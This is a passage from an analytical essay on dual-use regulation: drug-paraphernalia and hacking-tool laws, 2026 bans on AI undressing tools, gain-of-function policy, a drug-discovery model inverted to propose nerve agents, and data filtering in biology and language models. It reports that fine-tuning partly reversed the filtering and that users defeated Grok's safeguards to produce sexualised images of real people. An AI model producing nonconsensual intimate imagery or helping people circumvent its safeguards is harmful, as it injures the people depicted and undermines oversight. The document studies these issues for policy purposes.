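Whether an item counts as drug paraphernalia depends largely on how a shop sells it. The federal ban covers equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and Congress listed evidence a court may consider, including the instructions, the advertising, how the shop displays the item, how much of the shop's income comes from it, and its lawful uses in the community. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "primarily intended" refers to how customers in general are likely to use an item, regardless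 of what the seller wants, but that the seller must know about that likely use. Razor blades and scales are not normally paraphernalia, but they can be if a shop displays and sells them in certain ways. The law exempts items traditionally used with tobacco, which protects ordinary tobacconists.

Laws on hacking tools matter most to security testers, who use many of the same programs as criminals. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise supplying programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the supplier intends that use. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected a ban on everything that could help a hacker. They expected the word "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools, and added an explicit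 protection for authorised testing.

The UK went further. Since 2008, the Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in a hacking offence, even if hacking isn't its main use. Someone who publishes a password cracker for fellow testers knows that a few of the people who download it are probably thieves. To address this, prosecutors are advised to consider whether the tool is sold through legitimate channels, how widely it is used lawfully, and whether its developer made it for crime. These are sensible questions, but they leave testers dependent on prosecutors' restraint. Developers of security tools built on AI agents face the same uncertainty.

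### Bans on undressing tools

Most of these older laws allow a tool with many lawful uses. Legislators who wanted to stop AI tools from undressing people in images had to decide whether to make the same allowance for general image editors.

Since June 29, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use, so the defendant's private purpose isn't decisive. A defendant can escape conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted.

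A dedicated clothes-removal app clearly meets the definition. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers explaining the proposed offence, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it would cover all such generators, whether or not the people depicted had consented. An app that reliably checked for consent would at least have an argument under the reasonable-steps defence.

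A general image editor is harder to classify. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence as covering a tool that "can generate" intimate images, which would include almost any powerful image model without filters. But courts apply the Act itself, which requires that someone made or supplied the tool *for* that use. A company could argue that it made its editor for general editing. Prosecutors could point to a menu option for nudity, suggestive advertisements or many complaints that the company ignored. It is uncertain how a court would treat an editor with no such features and no filter.

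The Act lists further defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, but none for independent researchers. Researchers who only test an existing app don't need a defence, because they neither make nor supply the app, but those who build a generator to produce examples for detection software might need one.

The EU's ban is more explicit about general systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Providers may not put a system on the market if it is intended to produce this material. This covers dedicated apps, though an app for intimate images is exempt if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

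A provider can also break the rule without intending the forbidden output. The ban applies if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make that output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A general image editor that will produce a nude image of a customer's colleague on request is therefore illegal, even if its terms of service forbid such requests. An editor with effective filters is legal, even if its underlying model could make the image. The recitals also allow companies to keep developing the capability itself.

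Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report. Cox did not have to act on copyright notices, but an image company that failed to act on complaints about images that undress people would be breaking European law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

For organisations and professionals that use these systems, the ban depends on their purpose, so a business doesn't break the ban by retouching product photographs with a poorly safeguarded editor. The AI Act's rules for users don't apply to purely personal activity, so a man who sits at home and makes a fake nude from a picture of his neighbour is subject to national criminal law instead.

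Under the recitals, the ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly clothed people if they don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. This gap matters for ordinary harassment. An image editor that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent may be legal, even though she may find the picture nearly as humiliating as one the ban covers.

The ban was not in the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The digital-rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibitions. One result is that the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, while its guidelines were still a draft. The public can comment on them until January 8, 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’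 apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. The next day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but it shows that these sites did not close voluntarily.

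In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers publishing intimate images and removing them from websites, but leaves regulation of the tools to the states. Texas and California have passed laws aimed at operators of undressing services, but Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Since August 1, under Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who controls a website, app or other service must not "allow a user" to use it to undress an identifiable person in an image. The ban applies only if the result is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body was that person's. Advertising such a service is also illegal.

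Minnesota's definition applies regardless of a service's main purpose, so a clothes-removal app and a general chatbot break the same rule if they produce the picture. The definition doesn't mention consent, so an app that undressed only its owner's self-portraits would apparently be illegal. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue.

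The legislators protected traditional editing software by exempting services that require the user's "technical skill". They defined this as a substantial application of individual skill and judgement in controlling the output, which makes the exemption a test of ease. Painting a nude body onto a photograph by hand takes such skill, so the software is exempt, but typing a sentence into a chatbot almost certainly doesn't. The exemption is harder to apply when a user defeats a good filter. Devising a clever prompt may take skill, but pasting in somebody else's doesn't, and the statute has no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions. The company's best argument may be that it did not "allow" a use it was trying to block.

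### Why general-purpose systems usually pass

These laws use different combinations of the five tests.

| Law | Tests involved | A general tool with many lawful uses |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright after *Cox* | Share of use, but only whether a substantial lawful use is possible; promotion | Legal unless the provider encourages infringement |
| US interception devices | Design and promotion | Legal unless someone advertises it for eavesdropping |
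| US anti-circumvention | Design and promotion; share of use | Legal, except for any part built to break locks |
| US drug paraphernalia | Design and promotion; share of use among customers | Depends on the shop |
| Budapest Convention | Design, plus the supplier's intention | Usually legal |
| UK hacking tools | Likely use, plus the supplier's intention or belief | Depends largely on prosecutors |
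| England and Wales, undressing tools | Design and promotion; separability, through the defence | Probably legal with good safeguards, uncertain without them |
| EU, undressing systems | Design and promotion; ease; separability | Illegal if undressing is easy and safeguards are poor |
| Minnesota, undressing services | Ease; promotion | Illegal if an unskilled user can undress someone with it |

Legal tests based on a product's main use favor general-purpose systems. Suppose an undressing app makes 1,000 pictures a day, and 900 of them (90%) show people who have not agreed. Now suppose a popular image editor has the same function and makes 10 million pictures a day, including 9,000 undressed pictures of people who have not agreed. The editor produces ten times as many harmful pictures, but they make up only 0.09% of its output, a thousandth of the app's share. Its maker can also truthfully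 say that it designed the product for everybody, and can advertise only the harmless uses.

The leniency makes sense because if a small share of harmful use were enough for a ban, nobody could sell telephones, and makers of new tools would have to guess every crime their customers might commit. Blackmun's version of the *Sony* test would have protected these makers almost as well, since hardly any general tool is used almost entirely for infringement. But a low share of harmful use doesn't show that the harmful use is hard, rare in absolute numbers or impossible to prevent.

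Courts and legislators can avoid this result by examining the harmful function separately, as the judge did with the DVD software, or by making the maker's safeguards part of the test. The EU's rule is better for image editors because it lets a provider offer a useful product but requires it to address the harm. Minnesota's rule is simpler to apply, but it could punish a careful company for a failure it tried hard to prevent.

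Safeguards are a less satisfactory test for models that people can download and run themselves. In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation found a guide to making child abuse images with a mainstream image model, according to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Someone who retrains a model to undress people in images and passes it on has adapted and supplied it, so the British offence can apply to them. The original developer's duties are less clear. Under the EU's rule, they may depend on whether removing a filter counts as a "significant technical modification", which is hard to argue if a user can remove the filter in a few minutes by following someone else's instructions.

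## Dual-use research in biology and chemistry

Nobody can withdraw a scientific finding once a journal has printed it, whereas a company can add a filter to an undressing app or stop selling it. For more than twenty years, governments and scientists have therefore tried to work out which biological research needs special review before it begins. Reviewers have had to ask what the results would let other people do, because nearly everyone who does this research wants to prevent disease and looking for bad intentions is little help.

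### Seven classes of experiment

In 2001, researchers in Australia reported on an attempt to make a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice. They had altered the mousepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, and were surprised to find that the new version was virulent even in immune mice. Other scientists worried that somebody might make a weapon by doing the same with a virus that infects people. Later that year, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians.

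The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. Usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee, it lists seven classes of experiment that scientists should discuss before anyone does them, or at least before anyone publishes them in full. These experiments would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a usable weapon.

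All but the last of these classes are defined by what happens to the microbe, regardless of the purpose. A vaccine developer who needs to know which mutations would let a virus escape a new vaccine does the same experiment as someone who wants to defeat the vaccine. Ethicists have described the dilemma in much the same way. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes a definition that applies the test of same operation to knowledge, in which "one and the same piece of scientific research" can serve bad purposes as well as good ones.

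The classes are very broad, however. Biology students routinely make harmless bacteria resistant to an antibiotic so they can pick out the cells that have taken up a new gene. The committee knew that most research in its seven classes would be acceptable and wanted it reviewed, not banned. About 400 local biosafety committees would review proposals first and refer the difficult ones to a national committee. The National Academies preferred better communication between scientists and government to prohibiting whole areas of research. For publication, they relied on the voluntary judgement of scientists and journals. They thought vague categories of restricted information would harm defensive research more than the occasional dangerous paper would harm security.

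### What "directly misapplied" requires

The committee also recommended a permanent advisory board, which the government created as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board defined "dual use research of concern" as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten health, agriculture, the environment or materiel (quoted in Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

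The words "reasonably anticipated" limit review to what a competent scientist would expect, so reviewers would probably not have flagged the mousepox experiment. "Directly" excludes research that would help a weapon maker only after much further work, such as basic research on how proteins fold, which might one day help somebody design a toxin. The definition concerns misapplication by others, so a researcher's good intentions don't exempt the work from review.

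*Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* objects that it is hard to tell how people will misuse a piece of knowledge without "extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors". This is a good objection to estimates of risk, which depend on whether anyone has the motive and the skill. It is a weaker objection to identifying the hazard, because a reviewer doesn't have to know any terrorist's plans to see that a method for making a virus spread could help somebody spread it.

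Reviewers can also be wrong about the biology. When scientists reported a botulinum toxin that the existing antitoxin apparently could not neutralise, the journal published the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence did little harm in that case, but judgements based on "current understanding" had overestimated the danger of the toxin and underestimated that of the mousepox experiment.

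Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the label had failed to identify the research that needs extra scrutiny. Both were microbiologists who had served on the board. They thought the definition was reasonably precise, but people still disagreed about what it covered because applying it requires judging risks and benefits. They partly blamed the term "dual use", pointing out that a car can carry a bomb and a kitchen knife can be used for murder. Scientists also find it hard to imagine that anyone would misuse work they meant to be helpful.

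### The bird flu papers

The board's proposals had little effect at first. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, they received no official response from June 2007 until late 2011. Then Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each had led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human infections with H5N1, 340 of them fatal, but the virus had never spread from person to person in a sustained way.

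In December 2011, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to report the general result but withhold the details needed to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board was mainly concerned about deliberate misuse, and thought the benefits for science and public health did not justify that risk.

*Nature* collected the arguments in *The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner and colleagues, 2012). D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, feared a virus that combined H5N1's death rate with the spread of pandemic flu, and opposed publishing "a blueprint for constructing such an organism". CIDRAP's *Battle over H5N1 research continues in media, journals* reports that Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, thought the studies were unlikely to do much for flu surveillance or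 for vaccines against strains that emerge in nature.

Supporters of the research thought it would help health officials to know which mutations to look for. According to Scientific American's *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies*, Kawaoka argued that H5N1 viruses already circulate, mutate constantly and could cause a pandemic naturally. Physics Today reported that three senior US health officials, including Anthony Fauci, made a similar case in the *Washington Post*. In *Nature*, Fouchier and his colleague Albert Osterhaus asked why one country should decide the matter when most of the deaths had been in Asia and the Middle East, though they did not directly dispute the board's recommendation.

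The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. The recorded death rate was 59%, but the virologist Peter Palese argued that this was too high because doctors mostly counted patients ill enough to go to hospital. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* contrasts this with the reply of Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley, who thought blood tests supported a rate of 30% to 80%. Fouchier added that his virus did not yet spread like seasonal flu and ferrets infected through the air had not died.

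Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, made the most useful contribution on separability. Yuen wanted surveillance laboratories to have the genetic signatures, because finding similar ones in wild viruses might warn of an epidemic. Yuen also feared that somebody would release such a virus, by accident or on purpose, and so supported the board. The proposal was to withhold the methods from the public and give the signatures to laboratory directors who had signed a confidentiality agreement. Yuen expected this to gain time for stockpiling drugs and vaccines, but not to stop a determined government or terrorist.

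The board wanted to withhold most of the information that mattered for surveillance, so cutting a few sentences couldn't have made the papers safe without making them less useful. Restricting who could read the details was more promising. *Science* and *Nature* had said they would accept the cuts only if somebody set up a way to share the full versions with people who needed them. But in March 2012, officials told the board that cutting the papers would bring them under export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible. The board could then only recommend publishing everything or nothing. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's.

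The board cast these votes after the authors had revised the papers and after it had lost the option it preferred, so the votes do not amount to a finding that the details were harmless. Biology and export law both made the harmful use hard to separate from the beneficial one, though a government can change export law.

Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester, also writing in *Nature*, were more worried about accidents than about terrorists. They counted three escapes of the SARS virus in a little over 300 laboratory-years of work on dangerous pathogens, and took 1% as the chance that a given laboratory would have an escape in a given year. If 42 laboratories run that risk independently, the chance of at least one escape in a year is

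1 − 0.99⁴² ≈ 0.34,

or about one in three. Three escapes of a single virus are a thin basis for this estimate, and an escape need not start an epidemic. But the point matters for classification, because an accident needs no misuse. A board that asks only whether others might misapply the research will overlook a harm that the researchers could cause by themselves. Imperiale and Casadevall describe the whole debate shifting in this direction over the following years.

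### From review to prohibition

Soon after the March vote, the US government issued a policy for reviewing research it funded. A proposal needed special attention if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven effects, much like those in the Fink report. The policy would have covered the bird flu studies but not the mousepox experiment, because mousepox was not on the list.

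In 2013, the health department added stricter conditions on research that makes H5N1 more transmissible. The most important was that the altered virus had to be one that could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear in nature, research on how to fight it loses almost all its benefit but remains hazardous, because the only likely source of the disease is the research itself.

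That principle is a better attempt to identify work that is dangerous in itself than a list of effects. Two experiments may both make a virus spread more easily, but scientists may learn something about a future epidemic from only one of them. The principle is hard to apply because scientists have to predict what evolution could produce, and they will often disagree.

After accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu samples at federal laboratories in 2014, the U.S. government paused funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. It replaced the pause with new review rules in 2017. In May 2024, the White House combined the separate policies into one that covered more experiments, though according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Epstein mainly criticizes the policy for leaving out the "No Blue Sky"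 principle, although it still required the benefits of risky research to justify the risks.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for the policy to be replaced. Gain of function means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but the order used the phrase for research that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order's list of outcomes resembled the existing categories of dual-use research of concern.

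On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced the earlier rules with a prohibition on federal funding for such research. The new rules apply to any biological agent rather than to a list of pathogens. They still cover seven outcomes, most of them similar to those the Fink committee identified, including greater harm, easier spread, resistance to treatment and a wider range of hosts. The committee had wanted scientists to discuss such experiments, whereas the government now refuses to fund them. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

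The ban covers an experiment if it aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves one, or carries a substantial risk of doing so, and if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If the outcome is merely possible, the research counts as "potential" gain-of-function work, and an agency can fund it once an independent body has reviewed it and the researchers have changed anything that might make it dangerous. Outcomes that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely" don't count toward either category.

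Under a footnote, officials are to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible damage, so the ban is less absolute than it looks. A scientist who wants to study how flu becomes resistant to a drug can find "resistance" on the list, but can't tell from the list alone whether the work is forbidden. After more than twenty years of attempts, the definition still depends on judging risks and benefits, which Imperiale and Casadevall identified as the source of disagreement.

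In its summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government promises "a single, clear standard". Scientists on both sides of the debate over tighter controls doubt it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for being clearer than its predecessors (Zimmer and Mueller 2024), but he thinks officials could apply the 2026 version in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert who was more optimistic about the 2024 rules, thinks the new ones are meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes both. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function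 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that stopping this research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

Vague categories matter more now than they did in 2004. If a category only triggers a meeting, a mistake in classifying research wastes a few hours. Under the new policy, a scientist who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, so a cautious scientist may avoid any research close to what must be reported.

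The system is still incomplete. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until the guidance and the independent body are in place. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that receive federal money must report such research.

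The policy also doesn't cover most work done purely on computers, even if it designs a new organism. It applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than ban it.

### Judging a chemical by its purpose

American research policy starts from what an experiment would produce, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, starts from a chemical's intended use. The convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

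Chlorine killed soldiers in the First World War and disinfects drinking water today. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a waterworks to keep a tank of it, but the same tank is a chemical weapon if an army keeps it to release over a town. The treaty's lists of chemicals mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Novichok nerve agents had been illegal as weapons since the treaty took effect, although its members did not add them to the lists until 2019, after an attack in Salisbury, England.

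The words "types and quantities" are meant to stop people from evading a purpose-based rule by declaring a harmless purpose. A laboratory that says it needs a nerve agent to test gas masks can justify a small sample, but a warehouse full of the agent would show that the explanation is false. Inspectors can therefore check the holder's statement against physical evidence, which an official who reads only a company's terms of service does not have.

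The criterion regulates whoever holds a chemical, so applying it to chlorine doesn't require deciding whether poisoning people is one of its core affordances. It is much harder to apply to knowledge. A scientific paper has no quantity, and a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can use the same copy. Once the paper is public, there is no single holder whose purpose an inspector could examine. The same is true of an AI model that anyone can download.

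### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2021, a Swiss government laboratory invited a small American drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how its technology might be misused. The company's scientists had never seriously considered the question, so they tried a thought experiment on a computer. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

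The company's program proposes molecules, and other models predict how each would affect a disease and how toxic it would be. Normally, predicted effectiveness raises a molecule's score and predicted toxicity lowers it. For the experiment, the scientists made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. In less than six hours, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest were new, and the models predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents.

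This experiment is unusually relevant to the test of same operation. The program must predict which molecules are toxic to avoid them, and the same predictions let it search for toxic molecules. Separability is therefore poor, because without the toxicity model the program would propose more drugs that harm patients. The company can more easily control who uses the program and record what they do with it.

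Critics correctly replied that a predicted molecule is not a weapon. The predictions may be wrong, and the scientists neither made any of the molecules nor checked whether anyone could. An attacker would still need controlled ingredients, skilled chemists, a way to avoid being poisoned, and some means of delivery. An attacker also might not need a new molecule. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a nerve agent discovered in the 1930s.

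This criticism is about how easy misuse is, so it doesn't affect the argument that legitimate and harmful uses rely on the same operation. Proposing toxic molecules is a core affordance of a drug-discovery program that predicts toxicity, but making a chemical weapon is not, because most of the difficulty lies in steps the program doesn't perform. Newspapers confused the two when they ran headlines about an AI that "invented" 40,000 weapons. An assessor could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the program's output needs no protection because weapons are hard to make.

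### Leaving data out

Developers of biological AI models have tried to prevent harmful uses by leaving the relevant data out of training. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained to predict DNA sequences using about nine trillion letters of genetic code. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

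The exclusion worked as intended, and Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses and at judging mutations in their proteins. It could still predict which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful, and model the viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors may one day use against resistant infections. But the exclusion also makes Evo 2 less helpful to scientists who work on animal and human viruses for good reasons, such as designing a flu vaccine, than to those who study cancer.

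Excluding viruses that infect humans from Evo 2's training data offers less protection once the model is released, because anyone can download it and continue its training. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained it further on these viruses and found that it improved even on ones it had not seen. The improvement was modest on a harder task, recognising mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, where the model scored 0.6 on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result. Further training therefore partly reversed the exclusion, but the altered model still performed poorly.

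O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Some models learned from ordinary text, and others from text after an automatic filter had removed documents that might teach the background knowledge for biological weapons. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

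The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (a couple of thousand books' worth) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose dangerous knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, so a model that can search the internet may recover at least part of what its developers left out.

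Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how precisely a developer can remove a capability from a model. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. Removing individual tokens from the training data worked better than removing whole documents, because it reduced medical ability by the same amount with less damage to everything else. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, and for the largest ones it made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient. These results suggest that how well capabilities can be separated depends partly on engineering and can improve. It remains uncertain whether a real hazard, which may share most of its background knowledge with vaccine research, can be separated as cleanly as medicine.

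### Where panels and experiments disagree

The bird flu board could not remove the dangerous part of two papers without losing much of their value, whereas O'Brien and colleagues, in their filtering experiments, removed dangerous knowledge from a language model and lost almost nothing that they measured. The outcomes differed mainly because the bird flu papers had one principal result, which was the dangerous one, while a language model has thousands of uses. Losing some virology hardly changes the model's average score, but a virologist using it for virology would notice the loss immediately. Anyone who claims that a safeguard sacrifices nothing useful should therefore test it on the legitimate work closest to the hazard.

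The 2026 policy and Evo 2's developers also put safeguards at different stages. The policy mostly doesn't apply to a design until someone proposes to make the organism, which fits the critics' point about predicted molecules. Evo 2's developers intervened before the model could help with a design. Both choices make sense, because a funding agency sees the laboratory proposal and can refuse it, while a developer who publishes a model will never hear about most of what people do with it.

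Expert judgment and experiments have different limits. Experts on a panel can consider a whole chain of events, including accidents and motives, but they seldom learn whether they were right. No known attack has drawn on the bird flu papers since 2012. This could be because the details were harmless, an attack was too difficult, or nobody tried. Experiments give clearer answers to narrower questions. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts a sequence or answers a test question, and they can repeat the measurement after someone has tampered with the model. But they can't ethically test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, so they measure something related and have to argue that it is a close enough substitute.

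## What people did with AI image tools after release

Misuse of image tools is easier to study than misuse of biology models, because researchers can look at what people have already made. Grok is the best-documented example. Its account on the social network X answers requests in public threads, so outsiders could collect and count both the requests and the pictures.

### A warning in August

xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and short videos, on August 4, 2025. Users who turned a generated picture into a video could choose "Spicy" from a list of four options. A reporter for The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first try, without asking for nudity. Ten days after the release, fifteen organisations asked state and federal officials to act, in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025).

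The organisations had found on August 11 that the app did not offer the "spicy" option for photographs users uploaded. They called this limit a "small moderation choice" that the company could reverse at any moment, and warned that removing it "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

This is good evidence of foreseeability because it was written before the flood. The groups were right about the consequence, though it came through a different feature from the one they had examined. Their test is also evidence of separability, because in August Grok Imagine refused to apply the spicy option to uploaded photographs but still worked for everything else.

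### Eleven days on X

On December 29, X gave its users a one-click way to edit photographs with Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's picture with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) compares this single public reply with the older way of making a fake nude, in which the user had to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the image in private, and then post it somewhere else.

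On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The editing feature was already available for the last two of those earlier days, so the feature alone probably doesn't explain the jump. Millions of people had also just seen Musk demonstrate what the feature could do. This fits Norman's point about perceived affordances, although a new feature might have spread quickly over the holidays anyway.

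The consumer groups renewed their complaint on January 5. Their *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) attributed the images to "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company.

X then restricted the feature twice. On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

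### Who should answer for the pictures

Later in January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI that the ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, they accepted that the new limits seemed to have reduced the number of images, but wanted assurance that the limits would last. They also asked xAI to let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content. People could still have used the editor on their own pictures and on those of anyone who had agreed.

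Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Baltimore sued in March, alleging that xAI had broken consumer law by promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people. That month, three Tennessee teenagers also brought a class action, alleging that the company had neglected safety at launch and that flaws in Grok's design let users get around its restrictions.

xAI brought a case of its own on July 14, against a user. It sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought over what its own system produced for a user. xAI alleges that the man broke its terms of service and engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, and it wants damages and a permanent ban. The complaint also contains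 figures on enforcement. InternetUA's *xAI вперше подала до суду на користувача Grok* (2026) reports that the company said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, which had contributed to at least 244 arrests.

If xAI's account of this user is accurate, he needed a workaround, which counts against calling what he did a core use. But that has little bearing on the pictures of women in bikinis, which users got in January just by asking. Both uses involve sexualised pictures of real people, but the second was easier, so an assessor should judge them separately.

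Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards, and that limiting the feature to paying users did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". It also alleges that X's January statements about its new limits were misleading because the app and website still allowed the same edits. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Rankin notes that both lawsuits rely heavily on journalists' investigations, so they don't independently confirm what the journalists found.

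The company blamed "bad actors" and replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. It imposed the first restriction ten or eleven days after launching the editing feature, and banned revealing edits sixteen days after the launch. That is quick for a change in company policy, but slow for a tool that was posting about half a million images a day. No court has decided whether the states or the company are right.

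### Four counts of the same account

Several groups analyzed the images that Grok's account produced. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, collected 20,000 images from the last week of December and January 1, and used an AI model to label each one. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), found that 53% showed someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

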